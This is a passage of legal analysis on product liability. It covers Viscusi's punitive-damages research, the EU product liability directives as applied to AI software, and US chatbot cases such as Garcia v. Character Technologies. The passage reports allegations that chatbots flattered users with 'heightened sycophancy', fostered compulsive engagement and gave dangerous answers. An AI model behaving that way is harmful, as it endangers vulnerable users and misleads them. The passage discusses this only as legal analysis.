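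In the last version of the follow-up study, participants learned that similar analyses had led to stronger doors and stability controls, and that the company had chosen other changes that might save more lives for less money. Awards fell to the level for a company that had done no analysis, although this compares results from two separate studies. Viscusi (2002) concluded that awards depend partly on how the company presents its analysis at trial.

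### Why a company might stop writing things down

The careful firm from the earlier example has a study in its files predicting that guards would prevent $3 million of injuries, and it then decided not to fit them. A claimant's lawyer can present this as conscious disregard. The thoughtless firm sells the same machine but has no such study. If real jurors behave like those in Viscusi's first experiment, the careful firm will pay more in damages.

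In principle, a company whose analysis was correct should be safe from punitive damages, because the claimant must first prove that the company is liable, and under the risk-benefit test it would not be. The company is exposed if the jury disagrees with its figures or applies the consumer-expectations test instead. A company that finds a danger and removes it has little to fear from its records, because the danger will not injure anyone. The threat of punishment therefore mainly discourages companies from writing down their reasons for leaving a known danger in a product.

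Viscusi believes that this happened at General Motors. In 2014 the company paid a $35 million fine for failing to report a defective ignition switch that had caused at least 13 deaths. The 315-page report of its internal investigation did not mention any study weighing the costs and risks of the switch. Officials had instructions to avoid the word "defect". At meetings they gave the "GM nod", agreeing to act while knowing that nobody would. Viscusi attributes this culture to the punishment of earlier risk analyses. That is plausible, but large organisations can avoid responsibility for other reasons, and he offers no direct evidence that fear of punitive damages stopped anyone from writing a study.

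Strict liability itself gives a company little reason to avoid keeping written records of a design's dangers, because the court imputes knowledge of those dangers to the company and the claimant doesn't need a memo to prove it. Tietz, who wanted courts to deter dangerous designs more strongly, relied on this kind of procedural rule and on a heavier burden of proof for manufacturers. Memos become useful to the claimant when the jury considers punitive damages.

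### Protecting honest analysis

Viscusi proposes a safe harbour for companies that follow the government's method and use the value of a statistical life, which is based on the money people accept for taking small risks. If each of 10,000 workers receives an extra $910 a year for a job with a one in 10,000 chance of death, together they receive $9.1 million for one expected death, the figure the Department of Transportation was using in 2015. If such an analysis showed that a safety feature was not worth its cost, the company could present the analysis to the jury, but the claimant could not introduce it separately. If it showed that the feature was worth its cost and the company still left the feature out, the analysis would have no protection.

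The proposal rewards the right behaviour, but the company would still supply most of the figures. It could understate the number of deaths, and the claimant could not use the study to prove what the company knew unless the company introduced it first. Viscusi also suggests letting companies file their analyses with the department for approval, which would be a better safeguard if the department had enough staff to check them.

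Another remedy is to divide the trial. The jury first decides whether the design was defective, and hears evidence of the company's motives only if it has to consider punitive damages. Several states already let defendants request some form of divided trial. This fits the rule that motives are irrelevant to whether a design is defective, but it does not help the company once the second stage begins.

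Judges could also decide punishment instead of juries. Viscusi, in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, found that state judges made fewer errors about risk than jurors did. MacCoun was doubtful, because other studies had found hindsight bias in judges too. He cited Lempert, who, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, had criticised a related study by Reid Hastie and Viscusi, arguing that its data showed roughly equal bias in judges and jurors.

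Viscusi has gone further and questioned whether punitive damages against companies are worth having. Viscusi's *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations* compared accident rates, chemical spills and other harms in states with and without punitive damages, and found no significant deterrent effect. This evidence is weak for products, because manufacturers usually sell the same design in every state.

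The best reason for a company to keep an honest record of its design decisions is that the record can also defeat a claim for punitive damages. If a company recorded the danger, estimated it fairly and spent its money on a change that would save more lives, the record is good evidence that it did not disregard anyone's safety. Without the record, its managers can only ask the jury to believe them. Avoiding analysis altogether also protects a company poorly, since 85% of Viscusi's mock jurors wanted to punish the company that had made none. A regulator's analysis can help too. A Texas court overturned a punitive award against Ford over a seat-belt part because Ford's design was consistent with what NHTSA had found acceptable in its own analysis.

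A record of this kind helps only if the company values lives properly, which General Motors did not. Ivey valued a life at $200,000, so he put the benefit of preventing the deaths at $2.20 per car, far less than the $8.59 that the claimants in the Malibu case said it would have cost to move the tank. Viscusi repeated the calculation with $7 million per life, a typical economic estimate at the time of the trial, and the benefit rose to $77 per car. At that value, moving the tank was worth its cost if it prevented even one in eight of the deaths.

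## The European rule and its extension to software

American courts have separate tests for manufacturing defects, designs and warnings, but the European Union applies one test to all three. The test dates from Directive 85/374/EEC, which the member states agreed in 1985. A directive sets the result that each state's own statutes must achieve, so an injured person sues under national law, such as German or Irish law, and the judge interprets that law in light of the directive.

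Under the 1985 directive, a producer is liable for damage caused by a defect in its product. The injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but need not prove fault. A product is defective if it is less safe than "a person is entitled to expect" in all the circumstances. This resembles the American consumer-expectations test, but the word "entitled" means that the court decides how much safety the public may legitimately demand, which can be more or less than people actually expect.

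The directive gave producers a short list of defences, which did not include reasonable care. The closest was the development-risk defence, which addressed the problem that divided the New Jersey judges over asbestos. Under this defence, a producer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time of sale. States could leave this defence out of their law, and Finland and Luxembourg did.

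Britain's version of the defence protected a producer if makers of similar products could not have been expected to discover the defect. The European Commission thought this allowed producers to defend themselves by showing ordinary care, and took Britain to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. In 1997 the Court found no breach, but it read the defence strictly. A producer is judged against the most advanced knowledge it could have had access to, whatever the custom of its industry. The Court's adviser gave the example of a study published only in Chinese in a Manchurian journal, which a European producer could hardly be expected to find.

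Producers seem to have gained little from the defence. The law professor Gerhard Wagner told the German parliament in written evidence (*Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026) that he knew of no case in forty years in which a German manufacturer had used it successfully. He thinks its scope was always narrow, partly because courts judge a product by the safety people could expect when it went on sale. If a safety technology did not exist then, its absence does not make the product defective, so the manufacturer does not need the defence.

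### Infected blood and artificial hips

The phrase "all circumstances" is so broad that it could make a manufacturer's conduct relevant again. If a court may consider that nobody could have prevented a danger, the trial may become an inquiry into what the manufacturer did to prevent it. English judges, who apply the 1985 directive through the Consumer Protection Act 1987, have disagreed about whether to allow this.

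In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), 114 people sued because they had caught hepatitis C from blood or blood products. Doctors had known for years that some donated blood carried the infection, but for part of that time no test could detect the virus, and routine screening began only in September 1991. The blood authorities argued that the public was not entitled to expect a level of safety that could not be achieved.

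Mr Justice Burton held that whether the authorities could have avoided the danger was irrelevant. The directive lists the product's presentation, its expected use and the time of its sale as circumstances to consider, but not avoidability. Since avoidability is the central question in negligence, he thought the drafters would have mentioned it if they had meant it to count. The directive was also supposed to spare injured people from proving fault, and a claimant who had to answer evidence about possible precautions would in effect be arguing a negligence case. The public had not accepted that some bags of blood would be infected, so it was entitled to expect clean blood.

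The development-risk defence also failed. The authorities knew that some bags were infected, though they could not tell which, and Burton held that the defence does not protect a producer that knows of a risk and supplies the product anyway. Germany's highest civil court had ruled similarly in 1995 in a case about an exploding mineral-water bottle. Wagner explains that the German court allows the defence for designs and instructions but not for manufacturing defects.

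Mr Justice Hickinbottom rejected Burton's approach to defectiveness in *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), which concerned a steel hip component that fractured about three years after the operation. He reasoned that safety is relative because every effective medical product carries some risk. A court therefore cannot decide how safe the public may expect an artificial hip to be without considering its benefits, and in a suitable case it may also consider whether a safer hip with the same benefits was practicable. He agreed with Burton that the inquiry concerns the product and not the producer's conduct, but saw no reason to exclude avoidability from all the circumstances a court must consider. He found that the component was not defective.

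Mrs Justice Andrews also took the flexible view in *Gee v DePuy* (2018). More than 300 patients had received artificial hips in which a metal ball moved against a metal lining, and they claimed that metal debris had damaged the surrounding tissue. She held that shedding debris was not in itself a defect, since every artificial hip wears. The patients had to prove that these hips were abnormally likely to fail compared with others on the market at the time of launch, and the statistics did not prove it. She set the standard of safety as of the launch, but allowed later evidence on whether the hips had met it.

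The flexible view seems better for designs. The public's right to demand a guard on a cutting machine surely depends on whether the guard would work and how much it would slow the job. Burton's rule suits infected blood because a court can compare an infected bag with clean ones, just as it could compare the bad hasp in *Cronin* with a sound one.

Burton's worry about negligence is also less serious if courts consider a design's merits separately from the process behind it. Under *Wilkes*, it matters whether a safer product was practicable, but not how hard the manufacturer looked for one. Hickinbottom would therefore reach the same result for the careful, thoughtless and cynical firms, as Burton would. In practice, though, the same witnesses may talk about both the design's merits and the manufacturer's process, as in *Kim v. Toyota*.

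### Software becomes a product

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive for products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed this date from 9 December. Products already on the market by the cutoff remain under the 1985 directive.

The new directive explicitly defines software as a product. The European Parliament and Council add in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs explaining the articles, that software is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and that the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

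An invented claim shows how the articles work together. A company sells an AI program that controls insulin pumps. Marta, who lives in Germany, buys it in March 2027. The program learns from her glucose readings, and the company updates it over the internet. One night in October, a month after an update, the program gives her too much insulin. She has a seizure, falls, breaks her leg and cannot work for six months.

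Marta can sue the company as manufacturer. If it is based outside the EU, she can also sue the importer or the company's authorised representative in the EU, although Wagner warns that these representatives often have little money. The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that its owner does not use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data, so Marta can recover her medical costs and lost wages. Compensation for pain depends on national law, and Germany allows it. The company cannot exclude this liability in its terms of service.

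The claim becomes doubtful if the program only gives Marta an insulin dose to inject. In a 2021 case, an Austrian newspaper, the *Krone*, had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The Court of Justice held that wrong advice does not make a newspaper a defective product. The new recitals keep that rule, stating that information is not a product and that liability does not extend to the content of digital files. Wagner concludes that a company is not liable under these rules if its chatbot gives grossly wrong medical advice, even if someone follows the advice and is hurt.

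That reading is natural after *Krone*, but a court could instead hold that a dosing program that calculates the wrong number is just as defective as one that pumps the wrong amount. The recitals' examples of content are media files and e-books, which are made by people, whereas a chatbot generates its answer when it runs, and the recitals say that software can cause damage "through its execution". They also treat a navigation system's live traffic data as part of the product, although that data is information. Until the Court of Justice decides, developers of programs that only give advice are in a stronger position than developers of programs that act.

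The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed and supplied outside a commercial activity. If volunteers wrote the forecasting code inside Marta's program, the company that built the code into its product is liable for defects in it, and the volunteers are not. Supply can be commercial even when the software is free, and the recitals give the example of software supplied in exchange for personal data. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small Austrian software firms, doubts that a free tool on a company's own website would qualify for the exemption. The same doubt applies to an AI model that a company publishes free of charge to attract customers.

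The directive also excludes pure financial loss, meaning loss that does not result from an injury or damaged property. If an AI accounting program files a wrong tax return and the user has to pay a penalty, he has no claim under the directive. Neither does a person whom a program rejects for a job because of her race. They must rely on other laws, many of which require fault, so the developer's care in designing the program may matter again. The Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal that would have made fault-based claims over AI easier to prove.

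### Safety that can change after the sale

The directive keeps the 1985 test of the safety a person is entitled to expect, and adds the safety that EU or national law requires. Its list of circumstances is longer than the old one and still open-ended. It includes:

- the product's design and technical features
- its reasonably foreseeable use
- the effect of any ability to keep learning after it goes on the market
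- the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it
- safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity
- any recall.

The list does not include the manufacturer's reasoning. It also omits avoidability, so it does not settle the English argument on that point. The recitals repeat that only liability without fault can fairly share the risks of modern technology, which supports Burton's side. They also state that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a company cannot protect itself by listing every conceivable side effect.

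The reference to learning matters most for AI. According to the recitals, the public may expect software not to learn hazardous behaviour, and a company that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm. By that standard, the company would be liable even if its program was safe when it left the laboratory and became dangerous by adapting to Marta. A false reading from another company's glucose sensor may not excuse it either, since it could foresee that a pump controller would have to work with such sensors.

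If the company recalls the program after Marta's accident, the court must take the recall into account, but the recall alone does not create a presumption of defect. Under the directive, the existence of a better version or an update also does not by itself make a product defective. This protects improvements much as the American federal rule on later safety measures does.

Compliance with safety law is a defence only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect. The effect of breaking a safety rule is less clear. Wagner points out that under one article a product that falls short of the law is defective, while under another the court must only presume that it is, so the company can still try to prove that the product was safe. He expects that the Court of Justice will have to resolve the contradiction.

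The biggest change is to the defence that a defect arose after the sale. Under the old rules, a producer could escape liability by showing that this had probably happened. The new directive removes that defence where the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates. The company therefore cannot escape liability by showing that Marta's program was sound in March. It does not matter whether the overdose came from the September update or from an older fault that the company failed to repair.

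According to the recitals, this creates no duty to issue updates. A company may stop issuing them, but it must pay for injuries that result from the lack of a necessary safety update it could have supplied. Marta's compensation may be lower if she carelessly failed to install an update that would have prevented the overdose, but not because a hacker exploited a weakness that made the program defective.

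A claim normally expires ten years after the product goes on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts this period, and according to the recitals, an update or an AI system's continuous learning can count as one. This probably brings some older software under the new rules. A program first sold in 2025 falls under the 1985 directive, but a 2027 update that changes its purpose and adds a new danger would make it a new product.

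### Getting at the evidence

Marta does not know how the program calculates doses, and in many European countries claimants have had little power to make opponents hand over documents. Under the new directive, once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence. Her hospital records and the pump's log should meet that threshold. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read the documents. It can also require the company to present technical evidence in an understandable form.

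If a company does not comply with a court order to disclose evidence, the court must presume that its product is defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of such a malfunction, so this presumption would have helped Gladys Escola. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.

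Suppose Marta's dose was large but within the range that some patients need, so the malfunction is not obvious. She can use a further presumption for complex cases. If it is excessively difficult for her to prove defect or causation despite the disclosure, the court must presume whichever she cannot prove, as long as she shows that it is likely. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of such difficulty, and say she does not have to explain how the AI system works or why it is hard to explain.

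The disclosed records might show that 50,000 users had 2 unexplained night-time overdoses in the six months before the update and 12 in the six months after it. If nothing else changed, about 2 of those 12 would have happened anyway, so the chance that the update caused Marta's overdose is about 10 in 12, or 83%. A German judge normally requires near certainty, so 83% may not be enough. Under the presumption, 83% should be enough, and the company would then have to prove that its program did not cause the overdose.

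According to the recitals, this avoids reversing the burden of proof, which is formally right because Marta has to show something first. But in a case about AI, the result may be close to *Barker*'s rule on the burden of proof.

The German industry federation BDI (2026) objects that the new rules tilt a balanced system against industry and invite abusive claims, and it wants courts to read them narrowly. A European business group has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*. That request is reasonable, because the directive does not specify what probability "likely" requires. The complaint about balance is weaker, since the company holds the records and can rebut every presumption.

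The disclosure rules also have limits. Wagner notes that the German version applies only after a claimant has sued and does not cover documents held by regulators. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns companies that many member states do not protect communications with their in-house lawyers. A company might respond by writing less down, as Viscusi believes General Motors did. But most European countries do not award punitive damages, so an honest study of a danger costs a company less there than it might in California. Missing records can also hurt a company, because the court presumes a defect if the law requires a product to log its own operation and the product has no means of doing so.

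### What nobody could have discovered

The development-risk defence is the last one open to the insulin company. The company might argue that it tested the program for a year and that nobody could have predicted how the update would interact with what the program had learned about Marta.

The year of testing does not help by itself. The recitals measure knowledge by reference to the most advanced level accessible, "and not to the actual knowledge" of the company. The defence fails if a simulation that university researchers already used would have revealed the problem, even if no competitor ran such simulations.

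Whether the defence succeeds depends on how precisely the defect must have been discoverable. Every AI developer knows that learning systems sometimes behave dangerously in ways nobody can predict. The blood authorities similarly knew that some bags were infected, but not which ones. If courts apply Burton's reasoning to AI, a developer that knows of the general risk bears it, and the defence will rarely succeed. The company can reply that a fault in a program is present in every copy, so it is a design defect, for which even the German courts allow the defence. This reply has some force if the specific fault was truly new, but little if the company means only that it could not predict which patient would be hurt.

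It is also uncertain which date applies when judging what was knowable. The article refers to the time of sale "or" the period in which the manufacturer had control, while the recital explaining it mentions only the period of control. Suppose that in June, three months before the update, researchers publish a way to detect the fault. If the time of sale applies, the company might still rely on what was knowable in March. Applying the period of control fits the rest of the directive better, because a company that can still repair a product can use new knowledge about it.

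States may keep existing laws that exclude the defence if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They may also introduce new exclusions, but only for particular kinds of product and in the public interest. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) lists nine states that are keeping the defence: Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden. Some make exceptions; Germany, for example, excludes the defence for genetically engineered products. Finland will continue without the defence, so if Marta lived in Helsinki, the company would have to pay even for a fault that no one could have found.

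Wagner supports Germany's choice and thinks an exclusion for selected products is hard to justify, since any good argument for it would apply to all products. AI may be an exception, because its makers can often change a product after the sale and know in advance that it may surprise them. They are therefore unusually well placed to keep looking for dangers.

### Which states are ready

Every member state must have its new law in force by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith surveyed all 27 in August. The table combines that survey with later news from Germany and Austria.

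| Progress | States |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Hungary, Lithuania, Croatia, Germany |
| Draft law by August | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| Draft law since October | Austria |
| First steps only by August | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress by August | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

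Hungary was the first state to transpose the directive, in December 2025. The German parliament scheduled its final vote for 8 October 2026, according to its notice *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding 2026). The bill passed that day, and the official gazette published the law on 27 October, as Januschewsky reports. The Dutch government was still answering a parliamentary committee's questions about the bill in early September, in its *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2026). Austria's justice ministry sent its draft to parliament on 23 October and consulted on it until 12 November, but the government had not introduced a bill by 4 December, so Austria will almost certainly be late. The states that had published nothing by August are likely to be late as well. Northern Ireland must also apply the directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, although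 the rest of the United Kingdom need not.

Even the states that finish on time may not apply identical rules. The directive forbids stricter or more lenient national rules except where it allows them, but Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding wording for the "excessive difficulties" a claimant must face. Freeman and colleagues report that Danish courts will be able to order a company to compile new documents, while the Finnish draft covers only existing evidence and rules out fines for refusing.

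A delay matters to injured people because a directive cannot by itself impose obligations on a private company. If Marta lived in a country without the new law, she would have to sue under the old statute. Judges must interpret that statute in line with the directive as far as its wording allows, but they may be unable to treat software as a product if it covers only physical goods. She might then have a claim against the state for failing to pass the law in time, but she would have to prove that she lost the compensation because of the delay.

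## AI systems as products in American courts

The new European directive defines software as a product, but American judges have to decide whether it is one under each state's law. Their answer affects how much a developer's reasoning matters, because strict liability applies only to products. A company that provides a service is normally liable only if it was careless, so it can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care in making its decisions.

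### Is an AI system a product?

Software inside a machine causes little difficulty because the machine is plainly a product, but programs that people use through a website or a phone are harder to classify. Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) does not define "product", and all its examples are tangible things, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. The Restatement (Third) also starts from tangible goods, but it treats other things, such as electricity, as products if their distribution and use are sufficiently similar to those of tangible goods.

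Courts have generally refused to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher was not strictly liable for the book's contents. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, much like a compass. It added that software might also be a product if it fails to do what it was designed to do.

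A chatbot has something in common with both the book and the compass. The most important ruling on how to classify chatbots is the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he began using Character A.I., an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. According to her complaint, he became addicted to it and withdrew from his family and his basketball team. He died by suicide in February 2024. Garcia sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

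The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case before anyone had heard evidence. At that stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so in May 2025 Conway decided only which claims Garcia could try to prove, not whether the app was defective or had harmed Garcia's son.

The defendants argued that Character A.I. was a service. Conway separated Garcia's complaints about what the characters had said, including sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, from her complaints about how the app was designed. The design complaints were that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report a problem or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She relied partly on a Florida case in which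 a Lyft driver had hit someone, allegedly because Lyft's app distracted him. That claim concerned how the app worked, not any ideas it conveyed.

Conway's distinction is sensible but hard to apply to a chatbot. A jury can decide whether an app should check ages without reading any conversations, but mannerisms are harder to judge. Garcia's complaint described characters that stuttered and wrote sounds such as "Uhm", which is also how a novelist might write a nervous person. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", but this is true of almost any harmful content, since some feature of the design always lets it through. It might be better to ask whether the claimant can describe the defect without objecting to a particular idea. A missing age check would easily pass that test, and a human manner that the chatbot uses with everyone,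 whatever the subject, probably would too.

### The supplier of the model

Google had not released Character A.I. and argued that it could not be liable for another company's app. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the maker substantially participates in integrating it into a product and the integration makes the product defective. Garcia alleged that the founders had first built the underlying model at Google, and that Google had contributed technology and specialised computing power to the app. Conway held that these allegations were enough for the claim to continue.

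The same reasoning could apply to a company that licenses a general-purpose model to app makers and helps them adapt it. A company that only publishes its methods is safer, because Conway thought that similar technology alone would not make Google a component supplier. DuPont's experience with jaw implants suggests some caution about holding suppliers liable, but DuPont did not help design the implants, whereas Garcia alleged that Google was closely involved.

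Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing. She alleged in her complaint that Google had refused in 2021 to release the founders' earlier chatbot, citing its safety and fairness policies, and that its employees had studied the dangers of such models. Conway held that internal reports of this kind could support an inference that Google knew Character A.I. was defective. A company's caution about one product can therefore be used as evidence of what it knew about another. The design claim, however, did not require Garcia to show what anyone at Google knew.

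The case never reached a jury. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reported in January that the companies had agreed in principle to settle several families' suits. The court then dismissed Garcia's case, giving the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The earlier ruling is therefore one trial judge's view of what a complaint must contain, and other courts are free to disagree. Soon after it, the law professor Eric Goldman warned that early wins like this might offer claimants "false hope" (Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*).

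### Free speech and Section 230

The defendants relied mainly on the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Conway accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech, just as a beer seller had been allowed to assert the rights of young men whom Oklahoma barred from buying beer. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

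Conway reasoned that speech expresses something. The defendants had compared the app to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, but had not explained how a language model's words were similar. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who considered a platform that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts. Barrett asked whether any human being has made an expressive choice if a language model decides which posts are hateful.

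*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page on the case by the free-speech group FIRE, calls this analysis "cursory" and points out that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. FIRE has a point about users, whose interest in reading an answer does not obviously depend on whether a person wrote it. But even if chatbot output is speech, the First Amendment should matter more to claims about what the chatbot says than to claims that an app lacked a reporting button or even an age check, though age checks also burden adults who want to read. OpenAI faces the same dispute in a Florida federal court, where a widow says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. She argues that free speech does not protect OpenAI from her suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

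Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 may offer chatbot developers less protection. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a lie about his neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but not Facebook. A chatbot composes its own answers, so its developer would have to argue that the information came from somebody else, such as the user who typed the question or the people who wrote the training text. That argument looks weak, because the statute treats anyone who is even partly responsible for creating information as a provider of it. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 in its motion to dismiss.

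Section 230 matters more to social media companies, since users write most of the posts. Claimants avoid it by challenging a feature the company built. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents whose sons died in a high-speed crash sued over a Snapchat filter that let users record how fast they were travelling. The Ninth Circuit let the claim go ahead because it treated Snap as the designer of the filter, not the publisher of anyone's message.

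### What counts as the design

A chatbot's answers are generated by a model that the developer has trained on a very large amount of text and then trained further by rewarding some kinds of answer over others. The developer usually also adds filters and builds an app around the model. A claimant can challenge any of these choices.

| Part of the design | What a claimant might call the defect | A possible alternative |
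|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer rewarded answers that please users, so the model agrees with dangerous beliefs | Reward answers that correct the user |
| Filters | Dangerous answers reach the user | Check each answer before showing it |
| Age checks | The app accepts whatever age a child types in | Verify ages, or give unverified users a restricted version |
| Engagement features | The app encourages vulnerable people to keep talking | Limit long sessions or turn off memory |

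The lawyers suing OpenAI over ChatGPT challenge several design features at once. In a petition filed in November 2025, they listed a memory that stores intimate details, a manner that imitates human empathy, "heightened sycophancy" (excessive agreement with the user), an insistence on continuing the conversation, and availability at any hour. No jury has tested these allegations. The features also differ in how closely they relate to the content of what ChatGPT says. A jury can establish that the program remembers earlier conversations without reading them, but it can identify sycophancy only by looking at what the user said and how the program answered.

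Suppose a chatbot correctly states the dose of a drug to ten thousand people and tells the next one to take ten times as much. The wrong answer resembles a manufacturing defect, like one bad bottle in a case of Coca-Cola, because the developer intended the chatbot to give safe answers and may have published a document describing how it should behave. If a departure from that document is a manufacturing defect, the injured user does not need to propose an alternative design, and the developer's care is no defence, even in Indiana.

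The dangerous answer seems better described as a design defect than a manufacturing defect. All the users had the same model, and because such models generate text partly at random, any of them might have received that answer. Similarly, if a sander throws back one board in ten thousand, its design produces that risk, even though it handled the other boards properly. The developer's intention to make a safe product doesn't change the classification. Almost every manufacturer has that intention, so if every unsafe result counted as a departure from the intended design, there would be no design defects left. A manufacturing defect in a model would be something like a corrupted file on one server that made that copy behave differently from the rest.

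The user who received the wrong dose could still bring a simple claim in California under the consumer-expectations test, if the judge accepts that ordinary people know enough about chatbots to expect them not to give a dose ten times too high. Harcourt lost on this point because consumers had no settled expectations about a toddler at the controls of a Tesla. The user has a stronger case because she asked a plain question and got a badly wrong answer.

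### A safer alternative for a model

For most other harms, the jury will have to compare the chatbot with a version that the developer could have released. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot holds 100 million conversations about health each year, and one in a million contains a dangerous answer that leads to a serious injury. At $500,000 each, the resulting 100 injuries cost $50 million a year.

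A claimant proposes a filter, a second model that checks every answer before the user sees it. It would stop 70% of the dangerous answers and cost $8 million a year to run. It would also block 0.5% of the harmless answers, or about 500,000 a year, each costing the user $10 in lost convenience. Because the chatbot's advice is usually good, one in 50,000 blocked answers would lead to an injury that the advice would have prevented. The developer replies that the only sure remedy would be to refuse all questions about health.

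| Yearly effect | Add the filter | Refuse all health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries prevented | 70, saving $35 million | 100, saving $50 million |
| Running cost | $8 million | none |
| Lost convenience | $5 million | $1 billion |
| New injuries | 10, costing $5 million | 2,000, costing $1 billion |
| Overall | $17 million better | $1.95 billion worse |

Under the risk-benefit test, the chatbot is defective because it lacks the filter. Refusing every question is not a reasonable alternative because it would injure far more people than it protected. But the developer cannot defeat the claim by showing this.

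The result depends heavily on how often the filter blocks harmless answers. Each harmless answer it blocks costs $20 on average in lost convenience and risk of injury, so the filter stops being worthwhile if it blocks more than about 1.35% of such answers. If the experts disagree about that rate, the burden of proof may decide the case, as it could for the cutting machine.

This kind of evidence is easier to obtain for software than for most products. An expert can test a filter by running thousands of stored conversations through it and counting the results, whereas an engineer has to build and wreck a different car frame to learn how it behaves in a crash. But the claimant needs access to the model and the conversations, and the developer controls both. The same imbalance led Tobriner to put the burden of proof on the manufacturer.

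Causation can also be hard to prove. If the filter would stop only 40% of dangerous answers, it would prevent $20 million of injuries at a total cost of $18 million, so it would still be worth adding. But it would have had only a 40% chance of saving any one user, which is too low to prove causation on those figures alone. A claimant who has kept her conversation can get better evidence by running the actual answer through the filter.

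Changes to training are much harder to prove as an alternative design. A model trained differently might flatter its users less, but nobody can be sure without training it, and it might also refuse more questions or make new kinds of mistakes. A court that requires a reasonable alternative design should require more than an expert's assertion that better training would have prevented the injury. Claimants will therefore probably concentrate on filters, age checks and limits on use, which a developer can add to an existing model and test separately. The developer's own earlier or later models may help claimants if they behave more safely, though the federal rule excluding evidence of later safety measures limits the use of later models.

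### Unexplained behaviour and California's AB 316

The comparison does not consider why the developer decided against the filter or why the model gave the dangerous answers. This makes the comparison usable even when no one can fully explain the answers, as is often the case. The model calculates an answer using billions of numbers set during training, and no engineer wrote a rule that produced it.

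A developer facing a negligence claim can defend itself by arguing that the model's behaviour surprised everyone. In a related argument, OpenAI says it could not have known what the Florida State University gunman was planning and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

In a strict liability claim over an AI model's design, the jury mainly needs to know how often the model causes harm and how much an alternative design would reduce it. Tests can show both without explaining how the model works, just as Gladys Escola could show that a bottle had exploded without knowing why. The jury doesn't need the chatbot's own explanation either. A chatbot asked why it gave an answer will produce a plausible reason, but that reason is more output and may not describe the calculation behind the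 answer at all.

The developer can still argue that a risk was unforeseeable where the law counts only foreseeable risks, as section 2(b) does. As with the European development-risk defence, the outcome will depend largely on whether courts consider the exact answer that hurt the user or the general risk of dangerous advice, which every developer knows about.

California has excluded one version of this defence by statute. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Without the statute, a developer might have compared its model to a stranger who tampers with a car's brakes, whose independent act can relieve the manufacturer of responsibility.

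The argument that an AI system acted on its own would have been weak in a strict liability claim even without AB 316. Kimwood could not have escaped liability by saying that its sander threw the board without instructions. AB 316 probably matters more in negligence cases, and in cases against businesses that use AI systems someone else built. Under it, a hospital that lets a program set drug doses cannot defend itself by arguing that the program acted on its own.

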